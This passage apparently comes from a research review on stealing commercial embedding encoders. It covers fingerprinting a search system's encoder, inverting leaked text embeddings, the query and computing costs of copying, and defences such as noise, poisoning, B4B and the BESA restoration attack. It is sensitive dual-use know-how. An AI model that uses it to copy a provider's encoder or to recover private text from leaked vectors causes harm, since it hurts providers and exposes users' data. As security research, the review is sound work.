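Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere built its encoder from a BERT model. Cohere's published tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, uses BERT's software class. The encoder also has BERT's 512-token input limit, and its vectors contain 1,024 numbers, as BERT large's do. OpenAI's encoder accepts longer inputs and returns longer vectors, which suggests that it was built from a different model. If this guess is right, the copies shared a backbone (the pretrained model an encoder starts from) with Cohere's encoder but not with OpenAI's.

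They believe this is why Cohere's encoder was easier to copy. The copy of Cohere's encoder did better with 100,000 pairs than the copy of OpenAI's did with 400,000, but this advantage mostly disappears with more data and a larger copy. After training on 8.7 million pairs, the BERT-base copies reached 87% of Cohere's BEIR score and 83% of OpenAI's, while the BERT-large copies reached 89% of each. A shared backbone may therefore help most when the attacker is limited to a small number of queries or a small copy.

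Even that is uncertain, because the two targets differ in other ways. OpenAI's vectors are three times as long, and its encoder may be much larger. A better test would be to copy both targets again, starting from a backbone unrelated to BERT. If Cohere's encoder were still easier to copy, BERT could not be the reason. The earlier image experiments offer little help. The target's architecture made little difference to StolenEncoder, but its copies started from random weights.

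Tamber and colleagues advise companies to start from a model that attackers cannot guess, and not to reveal details such as the tokenizer. This is easy to do for a new encoder, but an attacker who cannot guess the model can try several public backbones on a small sample and continue with the best. In one comparison, 100,000 pairs were enough to separate Cohere's encoder from OpenAI's by eight points.

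A finished encoder's identity is even harder to hide. Raelijohn and colleagues describe how to find out which encoder a search system uses without seeing any vectors. The attacker sends the system a search query, then runs the same query with each encoder on a list of candidates. The attacker compares each candidate's results with the system's using the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both result sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of ten share nine documents, the index is 9/11, or 0.82. Any value below 1 rules the candidate out. Strange inputs, such as random letters or "Short answer only", can distinguish candidates that return the same documents for ordinary questions. The attack requires a public document collection and a list that includes the right encoder, so it can't reveal the backbone of a secret encoder. When it does identify the encoder, the attacker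 knows which endpoint to query to make a copy.

### Recovering text from leaked embeddings

Many companies store embeddings in databases, sometimes because they believe numbers are safer to keep than text. If the vectors leak, an attacker can try to reconstruct the text, an attack called embedding inversion. The best-known method, vec2text (2023), uses two trained networks. The first produces a guess at the text from the leaked vector. The attacker embeds the guess with the same encoder, and the second network uses both vectors to produce a better guess. The attacker repeats this until the guesses stop improving.

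Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text on the MS MARCO passages for three encoders and tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters. With up to five corrections, they recovered the following percentages exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces:

| Encoder | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 |
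| Mistral, mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 |
| GTR-base (public) | 14.8 | 11.1 |

The health-related texts in the test were prompts with repetitive wording ("What are the symptoms of..."), which may have made them easier to recover than real medical notes. The code snippets were the hardest to recover.

Elaasar and Lopes queried the real encoders throughout, and an attacker who can do that has little need for a copy. The attacker needs the encoder to produce training pairs and to embed each guess. A copy could embed the guesses for free and without the provider seeing them, but its errors would make the corrections to them less accurate. Anyone who had copied an encoder as Tamber and colleagues did would already have millions of real pairs for training.

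A copy is important when the attacker cannot query the encoder, for instance because a company runs it privately. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) assumes that the attacker has only a small leaked set of texts with their vectors. The attacker builds a surrogate from a public text encoder and a small adapter network that translates the encoder's vectors into the target's space. Training teaches the surrogate to imitate the target on the leaked pairs, and an adversarial part of the training reduces the remaining differences between the surrogate's vectors and the real ones. The attacker can then embed any amount of text with the surrogate, train a network to turn those vectors back into text, and apply that network to the leaked vectors whose texts are unknown.

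According to its inventors, the method was 40% to 50% more effective than the standard approach. The recovered text was still poor. Raelijohn and colleagues quote its results for OpenAI embeddings in Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the right order and equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction. On one set of sentences, the score rose from 0.14 for a network trained directly on the leaked pairs to 0.22 with the surrogate, and on news articles it rose from 0.06 to 0.13. An attacker might learn what a text is about from such a reconstruction, but could rarely read the text itself.

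The more recent attacks ALGEN (2025) and Zero2Text (2026) involve even less copying. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe them, both leave the attacker's own encoder unchanged and use a single linear map to relate its embedding space to the target's. In Zero2Text, a language model proposes sentences and the attacker's encoder scores them through the map, which the attacker keeps refining with embeddings from the target's API. Zero2Text requires no leaked texts, but the attacker must be able to query the API.

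### Encoders built on large language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the attack by Tamber and colleagues on a newer commercial encoder, or a theft of any encoder known to be built on a large language model. Many of the strongest recent encoders are built on one. The OpenAI results are still relevant because text-embedding-3-large remains OpenAI's most capable encoder and may itself be built on a large language model. Cohere has since released a newer encoder, Embed v4.

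Research on compressing encoders gives some reason to expect that the attack would still work. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) discusses training a smaller, ordinary encoder on similarity scores from a mixture-of-experts encoder, which uses only some of its parts for each input. The smaller encoder does not have to imitate how the larger one chooses among its parts, and a customer can compute the same scores from the vectors an endpoint returns. It is unknown how much of a newer encoder's advantage a copy would keep. The copies by Tamber and colleagues scored 11% lower than their targets on unfamiliar subjects, and a BERT model would have more to reproduce if the target were stronger.

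## What the attacks cost in queries, money and computing

The resources used in the published attacks are hard to compare because some researchers report the number of images and others the number of queries. Many researchers also attacked encoders that they had downloaded or trained themselves, so they paid no API fees.

The table below compares the attacks on full-sized encoders. Clarifai charged $3.20 per 1,000 images in 2022, and the table also applies that price to the two public image encoders. For text, the price per 1,000 queries is the bill divided by the number of texts in thousands. Quality for image encoders is the range of accuracy ratios over four tasks. For text encoders, it is the share of the target's average search score that the copy kept on the BEIR collections. The image figures from different teams are only roughly comparable, because Wu and colleagues tested their copies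 with simpler classifiers.

| Attack | Target | Queries | Price per 1,000 | Query bill | Computing time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StolenEncoder | Clarifai | 5,000 | $3.20 | $16 | 0.1 hours | 95–102% |
| StolenEncoder | Google, ImageNet | 64,058 | $3.20 | $205 | 30.4 hours | 98–108% |
| StolenEncoder | OpenAI, CLIP | 113,000 | $3.20 | $362 | 53.9 hours | 93–101% |
| RDA | Google, ImageNet | 400,000 | $3.20 | $1,280 | 10.8 hours | 94–99% |
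| RDA | OpenAI, CLIP | 600,000 | $3.20 | $1,920 | 16.2 hours | 81–97% |
| Tamber and colleagues, BERT large | Cohere, text | 9.2 million | $0.007 | $68 | 268 hours | 89% |
| Tamber and colleagues, BERT large | OpenAI, text | 9.2 million | $0.010 | $88 | 268 hours | 89% |

At these prices, one image costs as much as about 330 short texts, so queries are the main expense in copying an image encoder, while computing is the main expense in copying a text encoder. Copying CLIP with StolenEncoder would cost $362 in queries and about $40 in computing, at the $0.74 an hour that Tamber and colleagues quote for a newer graphics processor (GPU). For OpenAI's text encoder, computing costs more than twice as much as the queries.

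RDA sends ten crops of each image by default, so Wu and colleagues' 60,000 images require 600,000 queries to CLIP's encoder. That is more than five times as many as StolenEncoder needed for the same encoder. Wu and colleagues describe their image set as 0.015% of the size of CLIP's training data, but that percentage is based on images, not queries. Dziedzic and colleagues' attack on an ImageNet encoder used up to 250,000 queries, which would cost $800 at Clarifai's price.

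### The two Clarifai bills

Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai $16 for the queries they used to steal its encoder. Training and testing classifiers for four tasks through the API itself cost $931.60, because each of the 291,128 images in the four datasets had to go through the endpoint once. Even the smallest task, traffic signs, has 51,839 images and would have cost $166 by itself, ten times as much as the theft. At a fixed price per image, $16 covers 5,000 images, so an attacker who needs vectors for more than that spends less on queries by stealing the encoder first.

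The larger bill also covered measuring the target's accuracy, which was needed to calculate the accuracy ratio used as evidence that the theft had worked. A real thief could check the copy for less by spending another $3.20 on the target's vectors for 1,000 images not used to train the copy, then measuring how close the copy's vectors are to them.

Neither bill was necessary for these four tasks, because Google's ImageNet encoder, which anyone could download, scored higher than Clarifai's on all of them. The gap ranged from less than one point on MNIST to 14 points on traffic signs. Clarifai's encoder may have been better at other tasks, such as recognising the everyday scenes its customers photograph, but the experiment didn't include any. The $915 saving therefore applies only to a customer who had a reason to want Clarifai's vectors in particular.

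### Why training a copy takes so little computing

In their smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues trained each copy in about a hundredth of the time it took to pretrain its target on the same type of GPU. The target trained on STL10 took 26.27 hours and its copy 0.28. The times were 22.73 and 0.23 hours for Food101, and 12.50 and 0.12 hours for CIFAR10.

Most of the saving in computing follows from the training settings. The attacker used a twentieth as many images as the target's training did and made a tenth as many passes over them, so training the copy meant processing about 200 times fewer images. The copy had 34 layers and the target 18, though, which roughly doubled the work per image. Training on as few images for as few passes without the stolen vectors would save as much computing, but the vectors make the resulting encoder good.

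Pretraining an encoder on the same few images without theft also takes little computing. For 2,500 images, a twentieth of CIFAR10, it should take about 40 minutes with the target's settings, compared with seven minutes for the theft. Theft therefore saved about half an hour of computing and raised the accuracy ratio on traffic signs from 89% to 98%, for $8 at Clarifai's price.

In the best-known comparison, Liu and colleagues put the original CLIP at 255,744 GPU-hours and their copy at 53.9, a ratio of about 4,700. Wu and colleagues repeat the first figure beside 16.2 hours for their own copy. The ratio of 4,700 overstates the saving. The figure for the original comes from a run on 592 processors, which, according to OpenAI's paper on CLIP, trained the largest of its ResNet versions. Liu and colleagues copied a much smaller 50-layer version. The original training also produced a text encoder,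 which lets a user search pictures with words, while the attack copied only the image encoder. The hours are also for different processors, a V100 for the original and a Quadro RTX 6000 for the copy.

The comparison also assumes that the copy is as good as CLIP, which results on the four easy tasks cannot show. The encoder that Liu and colleagues pretrained on STL10 without any theft is a better guide to what the thief saved, because someone with a single GPU would never have trained CLIP. That encoder beat the copy on three of the four tasks and took 26 hours to train, half as long as the copy, though on much smaller pictures.

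### Cont-Steal's $11.83

Sha and colleagues estimated that using Cont-Steal to steal a small encoder, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10 with SimCLR, cost $11.83. Training the copy took 0.62 hours on an A100, which they priced at $2.934 an hour, so computing cost $1.83. The other $10 was for queries at $1 per 1,000, a price they took from Amazon's image-recognition service. Training the target from scratch took 20.01 hours and cost $58.68. For targets trained with three other methods, stealing the encoder cost between $12.00 and $12.13.

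Ten dollars buys 10,000 queries. Cont-Steal needs a new query for every image in every epoch, so with 100 epochs, 10,000 queries would cover only 100 images. Ten dollars would cover 10,000 images if the attacker queried one altered version of each and reused the result in every epoch, but that would be a different attack, closer to StolenEncoder.

Wu and colleagues count one query per image per epoch. In their experiments, Cont-Steal used 2,500 images for 100 epochs, or 250,000 queries. At $1 per 1,000, the queries cost $250, and the same $1.83 for computing brings the total to about $252, more than four times the cost of training the target from scratch. If the 10,000 in the original estimate refers to images, 100 epochs would take a million queries and cost about $1,000.

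This reverses the conclusion of Sha and colleagues for encoders of this size, because 20 hours on one GPU costs less than the queries. It matters much less for a large encoder. Even if CLIP had taken only a hundredth of the 255,744 GPU-hours, training it would have cost about $1,900 at $0.74 an hour, not counting the cost of collecting 400 million captioned images.

### What extra queries buy

Wu and colleagues compared the attacks on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, giving each attacker the same 2,500 images. They report accuracy ratios on seven tasks. The averages below are over all seven and over the six that remain without traffic signs, and the bills use Clarifai's price:

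| Method | Queries | Query bill | Average, seven tasks | Average without traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 2,500 | $8 | 64% | 71% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | $8 | 82% | 85% |
| RDA, one query per image | 2,500 | $8 | 90% | 89% |
| RDA, ten crops per image | 25,000 | $80 | 94% | 92% |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | $800 | 89% | 87% |

RDA with one query per image did slightly better than Cont-Steal, and its queries cost a hundredth as much. StolenEncoder scored more than six points below Cont-Steal, but most of that gap comes from the traffic-sign task, where StolenEncoder did unusually badly in this rerun. Without that task the gap is about two points, which hardly justifies spending another $792 on queries for Cont-Steal.

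Computing costs very little by comparison. Training for 100 epochs took 3.9 minutes for plain matching, 4.1 for Cont-Steal, 5.5 for StolenEncoder and 10.7 for RDA, which feeds five crops of each image to the copy. At $0.74 an hour, RDA's training costs 13 cents. Wu and colleagues also spent 13 minutes per method testing the copy after every epoch to keep the best version. To check whether RDA won only because it trained for longer, they gave the other methods 300 epochs, and RDA still did better on CIFAR10.

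A comparison at equal data favours attacks that send many queries per image. Wu and colleagues therefore also fixed the number of queries and let the number of images vary. The figures are the copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 in per cent:

| Queries | Method | Images × queries per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | StolenEncoder | 2,500 × 1 | 71.98 |
| 2,500 | RDA | 500 × 5 | 65.38 |
| 2,500 | RDA | 625 × 4 | 67.07 |
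| 2,500 | RDA | 1,250 × 2 | 71.44 |
| 2,500 | RDA | 2,500 × 1 | 76.36 |
| 25,000 | StolenEncoder | 25,000 × 1 | 76.23 |
| 25,000 | RDA | 2,500 × 10 | 78.50 |

They left Cont-Steal out because a budget of 2,500 queries would have allowed it only 25 images.

With 2,500 queries, RDA does best when every query goes to a different image. It scores 11 points lower when the same budget goes to five crops each of 500 images. This weakens the case for RDA's main idea, which is to average several crops. Averaging helps an attacker who has run out of images, but unlabelled images are free on the web, while queries cost money. Wu and colleagues don't report how RDA does when 25,000 queries go to 25,000 different images, but going by the smaller budget, that would probably beat 2,500 images with ten crops each.

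Using ten times as many queries raised StolenEncoder's accuracy by 4.3 points and RDA's by 2.1. At Clarifai's price, the extra queries would cost $72 for either attack. That is a small sum for a company but a poor return, since the first $8 of queries was already enough to reach most of the target's accuracy.

### The text attack's $286

Tamber and colleagues estimate that they paid $88 for embeddings and $198 for computing to copy OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The embeddings covered 8.7 million training texts and another 500,000 for validation. At $0.13 per million tokens, $88 buys about 677 million tokens, or 74 per text. The $198 paid for 268 hours on one rented GPU, at $0.74 an hour, to train the larger of two copies, built on BERT large. The smaller copy, built on BERT base, took 104 hours and cost $77 to train, or $165 including the embeddings. These figures cover one successful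 training run and exclude the researchers' time and any failed attempts.

Much cheaper copies are possible. Tamber and colleagues also trained BERT-base copies on smaller samples, which took about 6 hours for 100,000 texts and 20 hours for 400,000. The table combines those hours with each sample's share of the embedding bill. It gives the search score as a percentage of the original's, on questions about the same collection of passages that supplied the training texts:

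| Training texts | Cost, Cohere | Score kept, Cohere | Cost, OpenAI | Score kept, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5 | 95% | $5 | 83% |
| 400,000 | $18 | 98% | $19 | 91% |
| 8.7 million | $145 | 100% | $165 | 96% |

The first 100,000 embeddings cost about $1, and the rest of the $5 pays for the GPU. The copies retain less of the original encoder's performance on unfamiliar subjects, so these percentages overstate how well they perform in general.

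An attacker may not have to buy embeddings. Cohere published its encoder's vectors for the MS MARCO passages and the BEIR collections for researchers, and Tamber and colleagues point out that these can serve as free training data. If the attacker still had to buy vectors for the 809,000 search queries, those vectors would cost less than a dollar, assuming about ten tokens per query. The BERT-base copy of Cohere's encoder would then cost about $78, nearly all of it for computing.

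Price changes since 2024 have barely affected the total cost. OpenAI still charged $0.13 per million tokens in November 2026. CostBench, a site that tracks software prices, listed a 50% discount in August 2026 for jobs that can wait, which would reduce the embedding bill to $44. With computing at the 2024 rate, the larger copy would then cost $242 and the smaller one $121. GPU rental prices change faster than OpenAI's prices. With the discount, the larger copy would cost about $143 if the hourly GPU rate halved and about $441 if it doubled.

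OpenAI's paid tiers allow between 1 million and 10 million tokens a minute, so collecting the vectors for 677 million tokens takes between 68 minutes and a little over 11 hours if the customer packs many texts into each request. Training the copy takes four to eleven days.

Text embeddings are so cheap, though, that the theft pays for itself only after heavy use. The $286 would buy 2.2 billion tokens from OpenAI, enough for about 30 million passages of the length used in the attack or 220 million ten-token searches. A customer with less text than that would save money by paying OpenAI, and would get better search results. At Clarifai's price, by contrast, the theft paid for itself after 5,000 images.

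### When strong encoders are free

Someone who wants a good text encoder can now download one. Text encoders are usually compared on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a large set of tasks that includes search, classification and clustering. NVIDIA's announcement, *Llama‑Embed‑Nemotron‑8B Text Embedding Model Ranks First on Multilingual MTEB Leaderboard* (2025), gives the standings as of October 2025. NVIDIA's encoder, which is open-weight (anyone can download its trained weights), averaged 69.46, and Google's gemini-embedding-001, sold through an API, averaged 68.37. Another open encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, averaged 70.58 but ranked below both because the leaderboard orders encoders by how they place on each task.

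Free encoders have improved since then. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron-3-Embed-8B under a licence that allows commercial use. It led the multilingual leaderboard of RTEB, a newer search benchmark, with an average nDCG@10 of 78.46 on 16 public tasks. It scored 75.45 on the search tasks of the multilingual MTEB. These scores can't be compared with the published scores of the OpenAI and Cohere encoders that Tamber and colleagues attacked, because those come from an older set of tasks. But a free encoder of BERT's size had already matched both of those encoders in 2024.

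An encoder with 8 billion weights is expensive to run, so a thief might prefer a stolen copy with 110 million. But small encoders are also available for free. A version of NVIDIA's encoder with about 1 billion weights scored 71.04 on the same multilingual search tasks. The model described in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), from Google's family of open models, handles text, images and audio, and only two smaller models, both text-only, beat it on multilingual text.

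Developers can legally use the same method to copy an open encoder. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) has 677 million weights. Its developers trained it to reproduce the vectors of Qwen3-Embedding-4B, an open encoder about six times as large, and added contrastive losses for particular tasks. It averages 67.7 on the multilingual MTEB, less than a point below the score of Google's commercial encoder in October 2025. Developers who copy an open encoder pay for computing but not for queries, and they don't break a provider's terms.

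Theft no longer makes much sense as a way to get a good general-purpose text encoder, and it was already questionable in 2024. It could still be worthwhile where no free encoder is comparable, for example if a company has trained one on medical images or industrial records that nobody else has. None of the attacks described here was tried on such an encoder, and an attacker might struggle to find suitable inputs to send it.

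The other reason to steal an encoder is to get vectors that match a particular company's. Someone who wants to manipulate search rankings produced by the original encoder, or decode leaked vectors, can't use a free encoder instead. But a company that wants a copy only to search its stored OpenAI vectors privately can embed the documents again with a free encoder, if it still has the documents. This takes computing time but avoids the loss of search quality that came with the copy.

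## Defences that alter the returned vectors

Customers pay for an encoder's vectors, so the provider can't protect the encoder by hiding them. Honest customers and attackers send similar requests and receive the same vectors, so any alteration must harm the training of a copy more than it harms a customer's classifier or search system.

Altering the returned vectors puts honest customers at a disadvantage compared with attackers. Customers rely on the altered vectors both to train a classifier and to classify each new image. An attacker relies on them only to train the copy, which then computes its own vectors that the provider can't alter.

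### Keeping the largest numbers, and rounding

Liu and colleagues tried several defences against StolenEncoder. With top-*k*, the provider keeps the *k* numbers with the largest absolute values in each vector and sets the rest to zero. With rounding, the provider keeps only a few decimal places of each number. The table gives accuracies on traffic signs, in per cent, when the target is the encoder trained on STL10, which returns 512 numbers per input. The honest customer's classifier is trained and tested on altered vectors.

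| Change to the vectors | Honest customer | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.97 | 74.57 |
| Keep 100 numbers | 72.85 | 74.87 |
| Keep 30 numbers | 60.99 | 69.77 |
| Keep 10 numbers | 48.67 | 63.44 |
| Keep 1 number | 18.59 | 17.58 |
| Round to two decimals | 74.62 | 75.69 |
| Round to one decimal | 66.25 | 75.10 |

Keeping ten numbers lowered the customer's accuracy by 26 points and the copy's by 11. The customer's classifier has only ten non-zero numbers to use for each traffic sign, while the copy still returns all 512. The copy probably learns something about most of them, because different training images keep different numbers. Top-*k* clearly hurt the copy more than the customer in only one case, when the provider kept five numbers from the target trained on Food101. The copy then scored 28% and the customer 36%, compared with almost 80% without the defence, so the service was no longer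 worth buying.

Rounding the embeddings to one decimal place lowers the customer's score by almost nine points but doesn't lower the copy's. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0.04 for one photograph and 0.06 for a similar one. Rounding turns these into 0 and 0.1, whose average is still 0.05. A copy that gives similar photographs similar vectors will output about 0.05 for both, while the customer has to use the rounded values.

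Sha and colleagues tested rounding and top-*k* against Cont-Steal, and Wu and colleagues tested them against RDA. In both studies, rounding made little difference to the target or the copy, and top-*k* weakened the copy only by degrading the target's vectors as well.

### Random noise

Sha and colleagues also added random noise to every number in the embedding. When they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 10, the accuracy of the Cont-Steal copy on STL10 fell from 72.9% to 41.0%. The accuracy of a classifier on the target encoder fell from 73.4% to 9.8%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

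The copy survives because training averages over many examples. Let *t* be the target's true vector, *ε* the noise and *s* the copy's vector. If the noise is zero on average and independent of *s*, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s-(t+\varepsilon)\rVert^2 = \lVert s-t\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$$

The last term does not depend on the copy, so on average training still pulls *s* towards the clean vector. The noise in an average of *n* vectors has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so averaging 100 vectors reduces a standard deviation of 10 to 1. Cont-Steal queries repeatedly, so it gets about 100 noisy vectors per image over 100 epochs. Its contrastive loss doesn't follow the formula exactly, but it benefits from the same averaging.

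A customer who wants to classify one new photograph gets one noisy vector. The customer could reduce the noise by sending the photograph 100 times and averaging the results, but would pay for 100 queries. The provider could make this averaging useless by computing the noise from the image, so that repeated queries return the same vector. An attacker could still average over different images with similar content.

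Dziedzic and colleagues found that noise with an average of zero reduced the customer's accuracy about as much as the stolen copy's. They used 9,000 CIFAR10 images as queries. With a standard deviation of 4, the customer's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.1% and the copy's from 66.3% to 63.4%. Noise with an average of 10, which adds roughly 10 to every number in the vector, affected the copy more. With a standard deviation of 1, the customer's accuracy fell by 1.4 points and the copy's by 9.4.

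A classifier can cancel a constant offset by adjusting its bias terms, but the copy in this experiment had to learn to produce the shifted vectors. An attacker who noticed the shift could remove it by subtracting the average of all the returned vectors. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore describe their result as holding against an attacker who does not adapt.

The offset would also ruin ordinary search. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every number raises it to 0.996, and almost any two embeddings would score close to 1. Customers would have to subtract the average too, and instructions for doing so would help attackers just as much.

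### Poisoning the copy's training

Liu and colleagues had more success with changes designed to mislead the copy. The provider first trains its own stand-in for the copy, *f*′ₛ, on its own data. For each query *x*, it then looks for the small change δ that makes StolenEncoder's loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(f_t(x)+\delta,\, f'_s(x)\big)+\lambda\, d\big(f_t(x)+\delta,\, f'_s(A(x))\big) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

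The provider moves each vector away from the one a copied encoder would produce. The limit ε can apply to the length of the whole change or to the change in each coordinate.

With a limit of 0.05 per number, poisoning can be compared directly with rounding to one decimal, which also moves each number by at most 0.05. Each cell gives the accuracy on traffic signs for the honest customer and then for the copy, in per cent:

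| Target trained on | No change | Rounding to one decimal | Poisoning, up to 0.05 per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 75.0 / 74.6 | 66.3 / 75.1 | 60.3 / 56.7 |
| Food101 | 79.7 / 78.1 | 70.1 / 78.7 | 64.4 / 58.2 |
| CIFAR10 | 80.7 / 79.4 | 72.9 / 77.1 | 70.8 / 56.5 |

Rounding barely affects the copy, while poisoning with changes of similar size lowers its score by about 20 points. Rounding errors vary from image to image and largely cancel out, but the poisoned changes follow a pattern set by the stand-in, so averaging doesn't remove them. At this limit and the larger limits of 0.07 and 0.1, poisoning lowered the copy's score more than the customer's for all three targets, but the customer's score still fell by at least ten points.

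Limiting the length of the whole change worked better for one target, the CIFAR10 encoder. With a limit of 3, the customer's accuracy rose slightly, from 80.67% to 82.43%, while the copy's fell from 79.43% to 71.12%. The encoder pretrained without theft reached 71.40%, so poisoning removed the benefit of stealing without reducing the customer's accuracy. The same limit did little to separate the customer from the copy on the other two targets, where their accuracies were within 1.4 points of each other.

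Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that poisoning is not enough, because larger changes degrade the target along with the copy. Their experiment also favours the defender by assuming that the provider knows the attacker's training settings, including the distance *d*, the weight λ and the augmentations. A real provider would have to guess these settings, and the attacker could switch to a different loss.

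Only the limit ε protects the customer in this method. Dziedzic and colleagues analysed a version that would also look for changes that don't disturb the training of a customer's classifier. The provider would then need a second stand-in, for the customer's classifier, and the labels in the customer's task. Customers have different tasks, and the provider usually knows none of them.

### B4B: more noise for customers who cover more ground

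All these defences treat every account alike. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* instead adjusts the noise to each account's behaviour (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023). It relies on the observation that a customer with one task, such as reading house numbers, receives vectors from a small part of the embedding space, while someone trying to copy the whole encoder sends varied images and receives vectors from all over it.

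To measure this, the provider sorts every returned vector into one of 4,096 buckets using locality-sensitive hashing, a method that tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. In its standard form, the provider draws 12 random directions and records whether the vector points along or against each one, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations. The provider tracks the fraction *c* of buckets each account has filled. After 50,000 queries, the simple tasks that Dubiński and colleagues tested had filled less than 30% of the buckets, while varied ImageNet photographs filled about 80% after 100,000 queries.

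The provider next turns this coverage into noise. In the main experiment, the standard deviation was

$$\sigma = 10^{-6}\left(10^{\,6c/0.8}-1\right)$$

The noise level σ is 0.0002 at 30% coverage, 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. It grows about tenfold with every further 13 percentage points of coverage.

An attacker could spread queries over several accounts to keep each account's coverage low. To prevent this, the provider gives each account its own secret transformation of the vectors. It can shuffle the numbers, insert constants, apply an affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant vector) or make the vectors binary. A customer can still train a classifier on the transformed vectors. An attacker with two accounts must first map one account's vectors to the other's, which requires sending some of the same images through both accounts.

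Dubiński and colleagues tested B4B on a public encoder trained on ImageNet with SimSiam, another self-supervised method. The attackers used ImageNet images and the InfoNCE loss, and each account had a random affine transformation. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Who sends the queries | Defence | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | None | 90.4 | 75.5 |
| Honest customer | B4B | 90.2 | 75.0 |
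| Attacker, 50,000 queries | None | 65.2 | 63.1 |
| Attacker, 50,000 queries | B4B | 35.7 | 19.7 |
| Attacker, 100,000 queries | None | 68.1 | 61.5 |
| Attacker, 100,000 queries | B4B | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| Attacker, two accounts with 50,000 each | B4B | 39.6 | 23.4 |
| Attacker, six accounts with 16,700 each | B4B | 26.6 | 24.3 |

B4B lowers a customer's accuracy by at most half a point but makes stolen copies of the encoder nearly useless. An attacker does worse with 100,000 queries than with 50,000 because the later vectors are so noisy. An attacker with two accounts spent 10,000 queries per account learning to translate between the two accounts' vectors. Using more accounts made the copy worse, because each account needs its own translation, which adds errors.

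Constant noise could not lower the copy's accuracy much without also lowering the customer's. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changed each accuracy by less than one point, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 cut the customer's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 65.1% and the copy's to 36.3%.

B4B reduced the copy's accuracy to almost the same level when the attacker made only 50,000 queries, even though coverage had not yet reached 80% and the noise should have stayed below 1. The affine transformation may have contributed by making the vectors harder for a network to imitate. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test an attacker who faced the transformation without the noise. If the transformation does contribute, an attacker may be able to weaken the defence by rescaling the vectors before training.

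### Which customers B4B would punish

B4B relies on honest customers having narrow tasks. For an encoder trained on ImageNet, Dubiński and colleagues expect tasks like CIFAR10 and SVHN, which have ten classes each. But a customer who wants to sort photographs into ImageNet's own 1,000 classes would send queries that B4B treats as theft. A company that embeds a large photo library or a general collection of web pages for search might do the same, and search is a common reason to buy embeddings.

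The provider can choose how much coverage to tolerate, but tolerating less can reduce customers' accuracy. When Dubiński and colleagues lowered the threshold in the formula from 80% to 30%, even the customer with the CIFAR10 task dropped from 90.4% to 88.1% accuracy. They also had to set the noise by hand for each encoder. For DINO, whose vectors are about a thousand times as long, they multiplied it by 1,000.

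A high threshold allows attacks with few queries. StolenEncoder and RDA both produced fairly good copies of small encoders with 2,500 queries. Those queries can fill at most 61% of the 4,096 buckets, and the formula gives noise of less than 0.04 at that coverage. Constant noise of 0.1 hardly affected the copies in the ImageNet experiment, although those attackers had 50,000 vectors to average over. At B4B's main settings, the noise alone would therefore probably not have stopped the 2,500-query attacks.

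The secret transformations also have drawbacks. Converting vectors to binary was the hardest transformation for an attacker to translate, but it reduced the customer's accuracy on SVHN from 75.5% to 68.4%. Affine maps barely reduce the customer's accuracy but are easy to translate in principle. Without the noise, 2,049 suitable shared images would be enough to solve exactly for an affine map between two accounts' vectors of 2,048 numbers, as with the toy encoder described earlier.

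All the tests of B4B used classification. A shuffle leaves the cosine similarity between two vectors unchanged, but a general affine map changes it, so a search system could rank documents differently under B4B. Two departments of one company with separate accounts could also no longer compare their vectors. Xie and Wu's 2026 attack gets around B4B.

### Restoring altered vectors

An attacker can also try to undo the changes. In BESA, the 2025 attack by Ren and colleagues, the attacker applies common defences to their own encoders to collect pairs of clean and altered vectors. They use these pairs to train one set of networks to recognise each defence and another to reverse its effects. The attacker then restores the vectors from the real endpoint and trains a copy on them with an existing method such as StolenEncoder.

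An attacker can restore the original values because the numbers in an embedding are partly redundant. If two numbers nearly always rise and fall together and top-*k* has set one to zero, the attacker can get a good estimate of its original value from the other. The defence is easy to recognise, since top-*k* leaves many zeros and rounding leaves few decimal places.

Ren and colleagues report that restoration raised the copy's accuracy by as much as 24.63 percentage points. This was for plain matching on MNIST, with rounding and noise combined, where accuracy went from 71.24% to 95.87%. Since MNIST is such an easy test, the CIFAR10 results for StolenEncoder are more informative, with accuracies in per cent:

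| Defence | Without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* | 63.6 | 76.1 |
| Rounding | 64.6 | 77.2 |
| Noise | 62.3 | 78.6 |
| Noise, not seen in BESA's training | 60.7 | 71.2 |

The gain was smaller but still considerable when the attacker had prepared only for top-*k* and rounding (last row). On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, restoration improved StolenEncoder by five to eight points against known defences.

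BESA's gain against rounding is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings of Liu et al., Sha et al. and Wu et al. that rounding barely harms a copy, which leaves little to restore. Ren et al. may have rounded more coarsely, or their restoration network may help in some other way. They do not list the accuracy of copies made without a defence alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much of the damage BESA repairs.

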